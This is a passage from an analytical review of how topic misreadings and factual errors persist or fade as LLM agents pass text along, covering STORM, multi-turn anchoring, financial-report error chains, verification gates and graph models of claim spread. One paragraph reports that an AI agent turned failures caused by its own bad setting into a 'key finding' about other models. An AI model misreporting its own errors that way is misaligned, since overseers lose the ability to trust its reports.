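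Under Bayes' rule, these pages shouldn't make it more probable that the user meant the animal, because a search about birds returns pages about birds whichever meaning the user intended. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1. With the invented prior of 0.95 for the animal, the odds start at 19 to 1 and are still 19 to 1 after thirty searches.

Suppose the model wrongly treats each bird page as evidence for the animal, with a ratio of 2. After ten pages, the odds are 19 × 2¹⁰ = 19,456 to 1 for the animal. Finding an album with the same title (a ratio of 18 in the earlier example) would have brought the odds almost level before the research began, but now it leaves them at about 1,081 to 1 for the animal.

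A language model doesn't calculate such odds, but a prompt full of bird facts could have a similar effect on what it writes next. The agent's assumption determines the query, and the results then seem to support it.

In STORM, the model can base each question on earlier answers, which leads it to many more sources. In 2024, Shao and colleagues compared STORM with a version in which the model wrote all its questions at once. The total number of questions was the same, but the average number of different sources fell from 99.83 to 39.56.

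The outlines got worse too. With GPT-4, the share of names in the human-written article's headings that also appeared in the outline fell from 45.91 to 39.30 percent. With GPT-3.5, it fell from 40.52 to 31.98 percent, slightly below the 32.39 percent the same model reached with no research. Shao's team conclude that a model needs to read relevant information to ask good questions. If the model has misread the topic, the same process would presumably lead it to collect many sources on the wrong subject and ask better questions about that subject.

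Wen and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect of misreadings themselves when they removed details from research questions. The agents' answers met far fewer of the complete question's requirements, but the cited documents supported the answers' claims about as often as before. So an agent can cite sources that support its claims while answering the wrong question. The experiment did not test whether each search makes an agent more committed to its reading.

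A search could also correct the misreading, but the expert would probably pass over the pages that reveal it. STORM's model sees the title whenever it writes search queries, so it might search for "Vultures 1 diet" instead of "vulture diet" and get a few pages about the album. The expert then has to answer a question about what vultures eat, and an album review doesn't help with that.

### Six interviews with one reading

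STORM's six interviews might seem to protect against this, since one confused interviewer would be outnumbered. That works if the interviews go wrong independently. Suppose each has a probability of 0.05 of misreading the topic, another invented figure, and let *X* be the number that do. The probability that four or more go wrong is

P(*X* ≥ 4) = 15 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95² + 6 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95 + 0.05⁶ ≈ 0.000086

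or about 0.009 percent. (There are 15 ways to choose which four interviews are wrong and 6 ways to choose which five.) Now suppose all six take their reading from one earlier step, and that step is wrong 5 percent of the time. All six interviews are then wrong 5 percent of the time, so a wrong majority is almost 580 times as common.

| How the interviews get their reading | None wrong | One to three wrong | Four or more wrong |
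|---|---|---|---|
| Each independently | 73.5% | 26.5% | 0.009% |
| All from one shared step | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| Shared in one run out of ten, otherwise independent | 75.7% | 23.8% | 0.51% |

The average number of wrong interviews is 0.3 in every row, so measuring only how often a single interview goes wrong would show no difference between these pipelines. In the last row, the interviews share a reading in only one run out of ten, but a wrong majority is still nearly 60 times as common as under full independence.

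A shared reading also removes a warning sign. With independent interviews, a few contradict the rest in about a quarter of runs, and a person or a checking agent could notice that some notes concern an album and others a bird. With a shared reading, the interviews always agree about the subject, even when it is wrong, so their agreement is not evidence for the reading. The roughly one hundred sources behind the interviews may be independent of one another, but they are about vultures and can't show what the user wanted.

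STORM falls between the first two rows. A misreading in the call that produces the perspectives can affect five of the six interviews, but the model is given the title again in each one and has some chance to interpret it afresh.

However, a fresh reading by the same model may not be very independent. If training has made the bird the most probable meaning of "vultures", six separate calls could easily all choose it. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) gives some indirect evidence that models repeat themselves in this way. In the study, 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Models that answer without an extended reasoning step converged on what Evans calls a "hivemind" of similar ideas, while reasoning models covered a wider range. Proposing hypotheses is a different task from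 interpreting a title, so the study doesn't show how often two agents would make the same misreading. It does suggest that the first row of the table is too optimistic for agents that share a model.

### How the outline commits the draft

Before STORM writes its outline, its sources could still include a few pages about the album as well as those about birds. The outline then largely determines which pages the model receives for drafting, because a program selects the pages closest in meaning to each section's headings. For headings like "Diet and scavenging", it selects pages about birds. An album review would rank near the bottom for all such headings, so the model would probably never receive it.

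Even a correct heading might not help much. Suppose the outline includes "Track listing" but the interviews collected only pages about birds. The program ranks whatever sources it has, so some source always comes first, however irrelevant. Unless the program requires a minimum similarity, the model will have to write the section from those pages.

STORM's article on LK-99 cites a guide to the video game *Battlefield 2042*, which shows that an irrelevant source can reach the finished text. STORM's pool contains only pages from the interview searches, so the guide must have turned up in a search, passed the filter for unreliable publishers, and ranked high enough for the program to select it for a section. (The word "performance", which applies to both superconductors and video games, may have been the connection, but that is a guess.) GPT-4, which wrote the article, could still have left the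 guide out, but it compared the material's performance with the "dynamic resolution capabilities" of video games.

Usually the model stays closer to its sources. Shao and colleagues used a smaller model to check the citations, and it rated 84.83 percent of the sentences as supported. One of the researchers then read the unsupported sentences in ten articles. The most common fault was an unjustified link between separate pieces of information. An article on Lahaina, a town in Hawaii, stated that religion had always been the most important part of life there, but the cited source discussed religion in Hawaii without mentioning Lahaina. Other sentences paraphrased a source inaccurately or, like the one about the video game, cited an irrelevant one. Outright invention was not among the main problems. A model that mostly follows its sources will write a largely accurate article about vultures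 if it receives sources about vultures. The game guide is easy to spot because the rest of the article is about a superconductor, but no source would look out of place in an article entirely about birds.

Removing the outline gives some idea of how much it shapes the article. When Shao's team had the model write directly from the topic and the interviews, the articles lost relevance and coverage, as described earlier, and their score for interest fell from 3.99 to 3.33 out of 5. ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an article shares with the human-written version, fell from 45.82 to 26.77. Removing the outline also removed the step that uses headings to select sources for each section, so the experiment can't show how much of the decline came from each change.

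Another comparison in the same paper, between two baselines, concerns the headings more directly. The first searched for the topic once and wrote the article from the results. The second made an outline from the same kind of search, then searched the web again with the section titles and wrote one section at a time. The second scored 4.09 for relevance, against 3.05 for the first, and the share of names it had in common with the human-written article was 12.57 percent, against 7.57 percent. In a system like the second, a heading such as "Conservation status" brings in more web pages about birds, as well as selecting from existing notes.

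STORM has little chance to correct a misreading after the outline. It writes the sections in parallel, so the model can't compare a section with the others as it writes. The last calls receive the whole article, but as Shao and colleagues describe them, they remove repetition and add a summary without checking that the article is about the right subject.

All these experiments used outlines for topics that STORM had presumably understood. We can fairly safely infer that a wrong outline would have as much control, because the program matches sources to headings in the same way whether or not the headings fit what the user wanted.

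### Early conclusions that stick

In the stages described so far, the wrong reading survives because the agents see little that contradicts it. Models can also keep an early assumption after they receive information that should correct it. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this with 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code, solving arithmetic problems and summarizing documents. Each instruction was split into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message.

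In one of the arithmetic problems, Jay wants 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. The model learns about the melting last, and if it answers before then, it will say three hours. The right answer is five, because eight snowballs melt each hour, leaving a net gain of 12. To reach that answer, the model has to abandon its first one when it learns about the melting.

Across 15 models, the average score was 39 percent lower when the instruction came piece by piece than when it came all at once. Rewording the instruction explains little of the drop, because models that received all the pieces together in one list kept 95.1 percent of their original performance. Stronger models lost almost as much, with GPT-4.1 down 38 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro down 36 percent. The two reasoning models in the test did about as badly as the others.

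Laban's team ran every conversation ten times to see whether the models had become less able or less consistent. Performance in the best runs fell by only 16 percent, but the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but the result depended heavily on how the conversation went. The team attributes this mainly to models answering too early, filling gaps with assumptions and relying too much on their own earlier answers.

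A follow-up test on four of the tasks comes closest to isolating the effect of those earlier answers. The simulated user repeated all the pieces in a single message at the end of the conversation. The table shows two models' average scores.

| What the model received | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces in one list, no earlier conversation | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
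| One piece per message, then all pieces repeated at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| Each message repeats all the pieces so far | 65.3 | 61.8 |

In the first and third rows, the model has the same complete list when it gives its last answer, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower after a conversation than without one. Repeating the earlier pieces in every message helped even less. STORM similarly includes the title in every prompt, and these results suggest that the repetition only partly offsets the effect of the text that has built up around the title.

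Of the experiments on early conclusions described here, this one is the most relevant to misreadings, because the models' assumptions were often about what the user wanted. But the missing information came from the user, who has the final word on what the request means. In a writing pipeline, the correction would usually have to come from a web page, which models might give less weight. On the other hand, many agents in a pipeline start with a fresh prompt, so they have no earlier answer of their own to rely on, although they may receive another agent's notes.

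Later work supports the finding but disputes the explanation. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the models are capable enough and that the drop comes from a gap between what users mean and what models understand. The paper reports that a method based on this explanation significantly reduces the drop across a range of models. If this is right, the experiment is even more relevant here, because the failure would itself be a kind of misreading.

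Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, write that even frontier models do worse when instructions arrive in pieces. They trained small models to respond to a gradual conversation as each would to the complete request. After training, the models performed 92 to 100 percent as well in gradual conversations as on complete requests. Training can therefore largely remove this weakness, at least in small models and on tasks like these.

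Zhan and colleagues found a related pattern in how deep research agents use sources. They studied six agents on 100 questions chosen to provoke hallucinations, split the retrieved pages into passages, and counted a passage as used if it supported one of the agent's claims. The number of passages used dropped steeply in the later stages of a run, which they call the "Anchor Effect". If the early pages are about the wrong subject, an agent with this pattern would make less use of better pages it finds later.

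An agent that has already found most of what it needs has less use for new pages, so the drop isn't necessarily a fault. Better evidence of a fault comes from a score that rises when an agent skips highly relevant material while using less relevant material. This score tended to rise late in a run, even when the search results were improving. Zhan and colleagues suggest that agents may stop attending to new information once early findings fill their context.

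A stronger model made little difference in a small test on 20 questions. When Zhan's team replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in Salesforce's research agent, the share of use in the early stage went from 38.9 to 39.4 percent. If "early" means the first third of a run, as it does elsewhere in their analysis, an even spread would give about 33 percent, so the effect in this agent was modest with both models.

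Zhan and colleagues also describe a "Homogeneity Bias", a preference for information that many passages repeat. They grouped passages into clusters by content and looked at the most relevant quarter of the clusters in each run. Agents ignored 83.6 percent of the small clusters and 74.4 percent of the large ones, and all six systems ignored a larger share of the small clusters. In a misread run, a lone page about the album would be a small cluster among much larger ones about birds.

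However, the gap may come from how Zhan's team counted. They counted a cluster as used if the agent used any passage in it, so a larger cluster had more chances. If every passage were equally likely to be used and agents ignored 83.6 percent of clusters of one size, they would ignore about 0.836² = 69.9 percent of clusters twice that size. That gap is wider than the one the team measured, so their figures don't establish that agents prefer repetition. Even without such a preference, the lone page about the album is at a disadvantage because it has fewer passages for an agent to use.

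Both of these measurements concern the use of evidence in general, not misread topics, but a newer model has also built on an early mistake of its own. The case comes from the research group Epoch AI, which tests models on tasks from its own work. (None of the six models in a later round met the standard that Epoch expects of employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*)

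*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output length too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The error was in the setup, not in its reading of the assignment, but GPT-6 Astra treated the results of its own early choice as independent evidence, as an agent does in a self-confirming search.

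## Whether errors grow or shrink as agents pass text along

A simple calculation suggests that errors build up in a chain of agents. Suppose each of *d* agents has the same probability *V* of producing a wrong result, the agents go wrong independently, and no agent repairs an earlier mistake. The chain then produces a wrong result with probability

P(wrong) = 1 − (1 − *V*)^*d*

If *V* is 0.05, this gives 5 percent for one agent and 18.5 percent for four. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) applies these assumptions to agents under attack but states that they hold only approximately. Models from the same family often share biases, so they make errors together, and a later agent can partly make up for an earlier one's error.

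Two experiments measured what later agents do with errors, and their results seem to disagree. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) found that wrong numbers became harder to detect as four agents passed them along, with each agent seeing only the text from the agent before it. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found that answers contained less unsupported material after each agent, but there each agent also saw the user's prompt and all the earlier answers. Neither experiment included a misread topic.

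### A wrong number in a chain of four

Singh and Pawar built a pipeline that writes financial reports. A Researcher agent extracts figures from company filings, an Analyst calculates changes and ratios, a Writer turns these into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a Reviewer checks the prose for internal consistency. No agent after the Researcher can look at the filings.

The experiment used 140 questions from FinanceBench, which pairs questions about real filings with expert answers. After the Researcher finished, a program changed two or three numbers for each question, 346 in all. It raised or lowered amounts by 15 to 40 percent and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

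In the main example, the Researcher's text gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, but the true figure is $63.1 billion. The Analyst calculates that costs rose 8.3 percent in a year. The Writer then describes "significant cost headwinds" and links them to disrupted supply chains. The Reviewer, which has no filings to check this against, approves the analysis as well structured and soundly reasoned.

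A rise of 8.3 percent to $71.2 billion implies costs of about $65.7 billion the year before. The true figure would be 4 percent lower than that, so by the example's own numbers, the Writer has turned one wrong figure into a rise that never happened and given a cause for it. The example may be an illustration rather than a logged run, because $71.2 billion is only 12.8 percent too high and the program's smallest change was 15 percent.

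Errors can also grow when an agent chooses the stronger of two conflicting claims. *EAIR* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems in companies, includes 50 runs in which a customer record and a summary gave different statuses for the same deal. The agent that merged them chose the more committal version in 41 of the runs and never flagged the contradiction. If merging errors mostly go in one direction, as they did here, later merges won't cancel them out.

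### What the detection rates measure

Singh and Pawar searched each agent's text for the 346 errors using two detectors. GPT-4o audited the text without any sources and flagged claims that looked suspicious. A separate program compared the numbers with the correct answers, the supporting evidence and the Researcher's original text.

| Text checked | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program | Found by at least one |
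|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Both rates fell most when the Analyst took over. A detector can compare a raw figure directly with a filing, but it has to recalculate a growth rate. The Reviewer's edits made little difference. By the end, 23.7 percent of the errors escaped both detectors.

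Singh and Pawar conclude that the pipeline makes errors invisible, and they state that every error was detectable at the start. That is slightly off, since their table shows that about 2 percent escaped both detectors in the Researcher's text. A more serious problem is that the rates are shares of all 346 errors, including any whose numbers had dropped out of the text and so could not be detected.

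Many of the wrong numbers probably did drop out. A separate experiment, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-4o mini for the agents, measured how many wrong numbers remained after each stage. Without any checks, 96.8 percent remained in the Researcher's text, 92.2 percent in the Analyst's, 65.9 percent in the Writer's and 60.7 percent in the Reviewer's. The first figure is below 100 percent because the count missed some numbers whose units had changed. The Writer presumably leaves out many figures because it has only a few hundred words to fill. Detection rates therefore fell both because some errors became harder to see and because others disappeared, but the change of model makes it impossible to separate the two effects.

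About four in ten wrong numbers were gone by the end, although no agent could check them against a source. This may overstate how much errors shrink, because the count seems to include only the wrong number itself. If the Writer dropped the $71.2 billion but kept the 8.3 percent rise, the error would count as gone even though its consequence stayed in the report.

Singh and Pawar also describe errors that have become part of a narrative as nearly unrecoverable. But the program still found 67.1 percent of the errors in the final text, slightly more than it found in the Writer's text. A checker with the right reference values could evidently recover many of them.

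A checker without the sources has to rely on what looks plausible. When five models searched the Researcher's text for errors without seeing the sources, their detection rates ranged from 51.4 percent for Llama 3 70B to 87.0 percent for Qwen3.5-397B. Four of the models also had results broken down by type of error, and they found 71 to 98 percent of the wrong percentages but only 49 to 86 percent of the wrong dollar amounts. A profit margin that is off by ten points often looks odd, whereas a cost of $71.2 billion is believable for a company the size of Boeing.

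### Gates at each handoff

The experiment with Gemini compared three versions of the pipeline. One had no checks, one had a single check after the Reviewer, and one had a verification gate at each of the three handoffs. At each gate, a program compared the numbers with reference values and attached corrections for the next agent.

Wrong numbers survived into the final report in 60.7 percent of cases without checks, 58.4 percent with the final check and 16.2 percent with the gates. Without checks, 26 out of 140 reports were free of the inserted errors, compared with 28 with the final check and 96 with the gates. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one.

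However, the comparison doesn't isolate timing, because no agent came after the final check to correct the errors it detected. Both versions without gates therefore produced their reports in the same way, and the 2.3-point difference between them is probably due to chance.

A fairer test would let the final check send the report back for correction. If it found and repaired wrong numbers at the program's detection rate in the earlier experiment, 67.1 percent, survival would fall from 60.7 percent to about 20 percent, close to the 16.2 percent with gates. This rough estimate combines results from different models, but it suggests that much of the gates' advantage may come from their ability to correct errors.

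The gates also seemed to make the reports worse. A scorer rated the reports' internal consistency at 3.93 out of 5 with gates, 4.44 with the final check and 4.16 without checks. Singh and Pawar attribute the 0.51-point gap between the first two scores to the gates. But the two versions without gates produced their reports in the same way and still differ by 0.28 points, so some of the 0.51 may be noise as well.

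Part of the drop in score is probably real. The gates flagged 266 errors, and in 87 of those cases the wrong number was removed but not replaced with the correct one. Only one of the 266 flags was a false alarm, so false alarms don't explain the drop. But the scorer had no access to the true figures, so the scores couldn't reflect the gated reports' greater accuracy.

### A formula that assumes independent misses

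Singh and Pawar model the pipeline as a Markov process, in which the probability of the next step depends only on the present state. An error starts as a raw fact, becomes part of a calculation, then part of a narrative, and finally becomes invisible. If *s*ₖ is the probability that an error escapes gate *k*, their formula for three gates is

P(survival) = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × *s*₃ = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

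They compare this 10.6 percent with the measured survival of 16.2 percent and attribute the gap to numbers that the gates failed to match after an agent had reformatted them. But an error can pass every gate and still not survive, because the Writer can drop a number that no gate flagged. The product of the three escape rates should be compared with the share of errors that passed every gate. That share was 23.1 percent, more than twice the prediction, since at least one gate flagged the other 76.9 percent.

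The formula fails because it treats the misses as independent. The first gate missed 85 errors. If the misses were independent, the next two gates would have caught about 48 of them, but they caught only 5. All three gates used the same program, so if it couldn't match a number in one text, it would often fail to match that number in the next. Singh and Pawar also use the formula to predict that roughly 8 to 12 percent of errors would survive a six-agent pipeline with gates. If the misses are this strongly correlated, more gates of the same kind would help less than the formula predicts.

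The escape rates are also misleading. The published confidence intervals fit a sample of 346 at every gate, so an error no longer in the text still counts as a miss at later gates. The table below compares the number of errors each gate flagged with the number still in the text it checked. The last column is an upper limit because it is calculated as if each gate flagged only errors that were still in the text.

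| Gate | Errors flagged | Errors still in the text | Highest possible share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the Researcher | 261 | 335 | 78% |
| After the Analyst | 179 | 243 | 74% |
| After the Writer | 37 | 85 | 44% |

The last gate still performs worst, but its figure reaches up to 44 percent, well above the 10.7 percent that Singh and Pawar use.

They recommend putting the first gate straight after the Researcher, because that gate flagged 75.4 percent of the errors and the other two added only 1.5 points. This is sensible advice, but they never ran a pipeline with the first gate alone. After that gate had flagged 261 errors, 243 wrong numbers were still in the Analyst's text. Since the gate had missed only 85 errors, at least 158 of the 243 were ones it had flagged. (Some may have remained because the Analyst quoted the wrong value next to the correction.)

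The larger drop came one stage later, in the Writer's text, where the share of wrong numbers still present fell from 70.2 to 24.6 percent. Without checks, it fell from 92.2 to 65.9 percent. The second gate mainly repeated the first gate's warnings, but the repetition may have led the Writer to act on them.

### Chains in which every agent sees the prompt

In the experiment by Jamshidi and colleagues, 250 chains of two agents and 250 chains of three wrote about ten topics, including photosynthesis, DNA, black holes and the Roman Empire. The first agent answered the prompt, and each later agent read the prompt and everything the earlier agents had written, then wrote an updated answer. The reported results concern errors that the models made themselves.

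To score an answer, the team split it into separate claims. A program compared each claim with verified facts about the topic, and a language model judged whether the claim was supported. The hallucination score combines the two:

*H* = *w* × *H*(program) + (1 − *w*) × *H*(model)

The weight *w* is larger when the claims closely match the reference facts. The score runs from 0 to 1, but it isn't the share of claims that are false.

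In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. The team calls the ratio of the last score to the first the amplification factor, and a value below 1 means attenuation. The factor was 0.645 for the three-agent chains and 0.837 for the two-agent chains, where the score fell from 0.413 to 0.345.

Factual accuracy also fell slightly in the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769. If the later agents had mainly replaced false claims with true ones, accuracy should have risen. Jamshidi and colleagues think the agents removed or weakened valid details along with the errors, and their data on individual claims give this some support. The table shows what happened to claims at each handoff.

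| What happened to the claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% | 35.2% |
| False claim kept | 24.7% | 17.9% | 21.3% |
| Error weakened | 18.5% | 20.4% | 19.4% |
| Error amplified | 8.9% | 5.6% | 7.3% |
| Deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% | 11.4% |
| True claim distorted or needlessly removed | 3.4% | 4.1% | 3.8% |
| Meaning transformed | 2.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

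Corrected and weakened claims make up 54.6 percent of the total, while amplified errors make up only 7.3 percent. The table has no row for true claims that stayed true, so the percentages seem to cover only claims that were wrong before or after the handoff. A program matched each claim to the most similar one in the next answer and compared their scores, so a claim labeled "corrected" was not necessarily checked by a person.

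The fall in accuracy might also reflect a weakness in the hallucination score. The scoring program compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a text's meaning. Two sentences that give Mercury's diameter as 4,880 and 6,800 kilometers would usually have very similar embeddings, so the kind of error that Singh and Pawar inserted might barely affect the score. A true claim that is missing from the reference facts, however, would raise it. An answer that kept to standard facts about the topic could therefore get a better score.

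The score also depends on the method. When Jamshidi and colleagues left out the step that splits answers into claims, the final score was 0.338 instead of 0.272. As they describe the system, the agents never see the separated claims, so this step should affect only the scoring. The difference of 0.066 is nearly half the improvement they report for the three-agent chains.

### The order of the models

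The three models in the experiment were GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. GPT-5.3's average hallucination score, 0.417564, equals the average for all first answers. Llama's average, 0.272413, equals the average for the last answers in three-agent chains. These matches to six decimal places almost certainly mean that GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama always went third. The score may therefore have fallen because Llama tends to get lower scores, whether or not it has earlier answers to improve.

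A further comparison, in which the team tried all six orders of the three models, helps to separate these explanations.

| Order | Final hallucination score | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, DeepSeek, Llama | 0.263 | 0.772 |
| DeepSeek, GPT-5.3, Llama | 0.271 | 0.769 |
| GPT-5.3, Llama, DeepSeek | 0.286 | 0.776 |
| Llama, GPT-5.3, DeepSeek | 0.304 | 0.781 |
| Llama, DeepSeek, GPT-5.3 | 0.326 | 0.789 |
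| DeepSeek, Llama, GPT-5.3 | 0.338 | 0.791 |

The last model in a chain clearly has a large effect. Chains that ended with Llama had the lowest hallucination scores and also the lowest factual accuracy, so differences between models may explain part of the apparent trade-off between the two.

GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it answered first, but 0.326 and 0.338 when it answered last. Reading two earlier answers seems to have lowered its score by 0.08 to 0.09, a little over half of the 0.150 drop in the main experiment. This comparison of the model with itself is better evidence of attenuation than the headline result. A baseline in which one model revised its own answer also scored lower than a single answer, at 0.371 compared with 0.418.

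These figures are still rough. Jamshidi and colleagues don't report how many times they ran each order. The order that scored 0.272 in the main experiment scored 0.263 here, and a baseline with retrieval scored 0.333 in one of their tables and 0.352 in another.

The team also offers a formula for how the score changes from one agent to the next:

*h*ᵢ = *α* × *h*ᵢ₋₁ + *μ* × *H*(*p*) + noise

Here *h*ᵢ is the score of agent *i*'s answer, *α* is the share of the previous score that carries over, and *μ* × *H*(*p*) is the amount added by uncertainty in the prompt. If *α* is between 0 and 1, the scores settle at *μ* × *H*(*p*) / (1 − *α*). An unclear prompt could therefore keep errors in the text however many agents revised it. This is the closest the paper comes to describing a misreading, but the team reports no estimates of *α* or *μ*.

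The published averages allow a rough estimate of *α*. If DeepSeek always went second in the main experiment, the average scores in the three-agent chains were 0.422, 0.352 and 0.272, so the successive drops were 0.071 and 0.079. With a constant *α*, each drop should be *α* times the one before, which puts *α* at about 1.1. The difference between the drops could be noise, but the scores show no sign of leveling off. Using a different model at each position could also produce this pattern, even if nothing carried over from one answer to the next.

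Jamshidi and colleagues also planned to test chains of five and seven agents and to insert known errors in some runs, but they report no results from either. Their evidence that errors shrink comes from scores and automatic matching, not from tracing a known error through a whole chain.

### Two kinds of missing evidence

Many errors had disappeared by the end of both experiments, so the results disagree less than the papers' titles suggest. The experiments also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of seeing the prompt. Jamshidi and colleagues asked about textbook subjects, so a later agent could often correct a mistake using what it had learned in training. Singh and Pawar changed figures that an agent would rarely know from training, and their Reviewer checked only whether the report was internally consistent.

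The Reviewer would have needed the filing, not just the original question, to see that Boeing's costs were $63.1 billion. When an agent misreads the topic, the missing evidence is the request itself, so giving a reviewer the prompt could matter much more than it would have in the financial pipeline.

A more controlled experiment shows how much it can help if some agents have error-free input. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave multi-agent systems questions that required facts from several documents. They put a factual error into either the input shared by all the agents or just one agent's input. An error in the shared input lowered average accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while an error in one agent's input lowered it by only about 2 to 4.

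Part of this gap must arise because an error in the shared input reaches more agents. But that wider exposure also makes the experiment relevant to a chain like Singh and Pawar's, where the error enters at only one point but every later agent works from text based on it, and none has a clean copy. A wrong description of the topic would affect the later agents in the same way if they never saw the user's request.

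### What this means for a misread topic

Suppose the Researcher in Singh and Pawar's pipeline had to gather material on the album *Vultures 1* and mistook it for a bird. The Analyst, Writer and Reviewer would receive notes about birds, with no mention of the album. The Reviewer would correctly find the article consistent.

The attenuation they measured would not help much against a misreading either. The Writer can remove a wrong number by leaving it out, but if the whole article is mistakenly about birds, leaving out a paragraph on what vultures eat does not correct the mistake. The 60.7 percent survival rate for wrong numbers therefore can't be used to estimate how often a misreading would survive, and it may be far too low.

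The 16.2 percent survival rate with gates doesn't apply to misreadings either, because those gates, like other fact checks, never compared the text with the request.

A wrong cost figure is easiest to find while it is still a raw number, but a misreading of the task may become easier to detect as agents pass the text along. A wrong topic could be hard to recognize in the first few search queries, but it would be obvious in the finished article to anyone who had the request. By then the pipeline would have to redo the research, the outline and the draft, whereas at the first handoff it might need to change only a line. Early checks could therefore be worthwhile for misreadings too, but mainly because early repairs take less work.

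The chains in the experiment by Jamshidi and colleagues look better able to correct a misreading, because each agent can compare the earlier answers with the prompt. However, STORM kept the title visible throughout and still wrote about the animal. Topics in the experiment, such as photosynthesis and DNA, have one dominant meaning, so the agents hardly ever had to decide what the user meant. They also revised their answers without retrieved documents, so if the prompt had been about an album released after their training, they would have had little knowledge to correct a first answer about birds with.

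The team also reports that average "semantic drift" in the last answer was lower in three-agent chains (0.257) than in two-agent chains (0.523). They define drift only partly as deviation from the original prompt, so the lower score does not necessarily show that longer chains return to the topic.

However, the average over all 1,250 answers was 0.262. If the second agents drifted about as much in both kinds of chain, the first agents must have averaged about 0.005. That would be surprisingly low for the distance between a prompt and a full answer, so the measure probably reflects how much an agent changed the text before it. On that measure, a first agent that wrote about birds would have almost no drift, and a later agent that switched to the album would have a lot.

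Yu and colleagues came a little closer to the problem by including irrelevant text among their four types of error. But their agents still had the question, and irrelevant text in a task the agents understand is a milder error than misunderstanding the whole task.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analyzed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 10 of them, a manager agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task, and the real question never reached the agents who had to answer it. Those agents were in much the same position as an Analyst who receives notes about the wrong subject.

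The other failures suggest that making the evidence visible may not be enough for agents to correct an error. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 runs, the contradicting evidence was in an agent's input and the agent never mentioned it. Agents sometimes responded to a problem by making a new plan, but the new plan typically changed the next action and kept the mistaken belief.

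Wang and colleagues studied only failures, leaving out runs in which an agent noticed an error and the system recovered, so their figures can't be used to estimate how often errors shrink. Claude, Anthropic's model, did the annotation, and the team has not yet compared its judgments with a second, human annotator's. Still, the figures give a reason to doubt that an agent will notice a misreading simply because its prompt includes the original request.

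## How the arrangement of agents and their agreement affect the spread

In a one-way chain, an error can only move forward and stops when the last agent finishes. Many systems have loops instead. A coordinator (also called a lead agent or orchestrator) may send instructions to several helpers and read their reports, or all the agents may write in one shared conversation. An error can then reach several agents at once and return to the agent that made it, which may treat the repetition as confirmation.

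### A model of how a claim spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe such a system as a directed graph, in which an arrow runs from agent *j* to agent *i* if *i* reads what *j* writes. A matrix *A* records the arrows, with *a*ᵢⱼ = 1 where there is one and 0 where there is none. The model follows a single false claim from round to round, using these quantities:

- *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim at round *t*, meaning that it states the claim or relies on it.
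- *β* is the probability that reading one agent with the claim makes the reader adopt it.
- *δ* is the probability that an agent drops the claim in a given round, through correction or forgetting.

An agent's probability in the next round is

*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*) × *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × *f*ᵢ(*t*)

*f*ᵢ(*t*) = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − *β* × *a*ᵢⱼ × *s*ⱼ(*t*))

The first part covers an agent that already has the claim and keeps it, and the second covers an agent that newly adopts it. If *β* is 0.2, an agent that reads two others with the claim adopts it with probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. With four others, the probability is 0.59. The model treats each of them as a separate chance for the agent to adopt the claim, even if all four copied it from the same place.

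While few agents have the claim, *f*ᵢ is roughly *β* times the sum of the probabilities for the agents that *i* reads. The spread then grows by a factor of about 1 − *δ* + *βρ*(*A*) per round, which is above 1 when

*βρ*(*A*) > *δ*

Here *ρ*(*A*) is the spectral radius of *A*, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. It measures how fast the number of routes through the graph multiplies with each step.

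### Five agents in three layouts

In a chain of five agents, every route ends at the fifth, so *ρ*(*A*) is 0. In a star, a coordinator exchanges messages with four helpers. Each route from the coordinator splits into four, which all lead back to it, so the number of routes quadruples every two rounds and *ρ*(*A*) is 2. In a mesh, each agent reads the other four, so *ρ*(*A*) is 4.

The table gives the expected number of agents with the claim when one agent starts with it, using invented values of 0.2 for *β* and 0.5 for *δ*.

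| Layout and starting point | *βρ*(*A*) | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, first agent | 0 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Star, a helper | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
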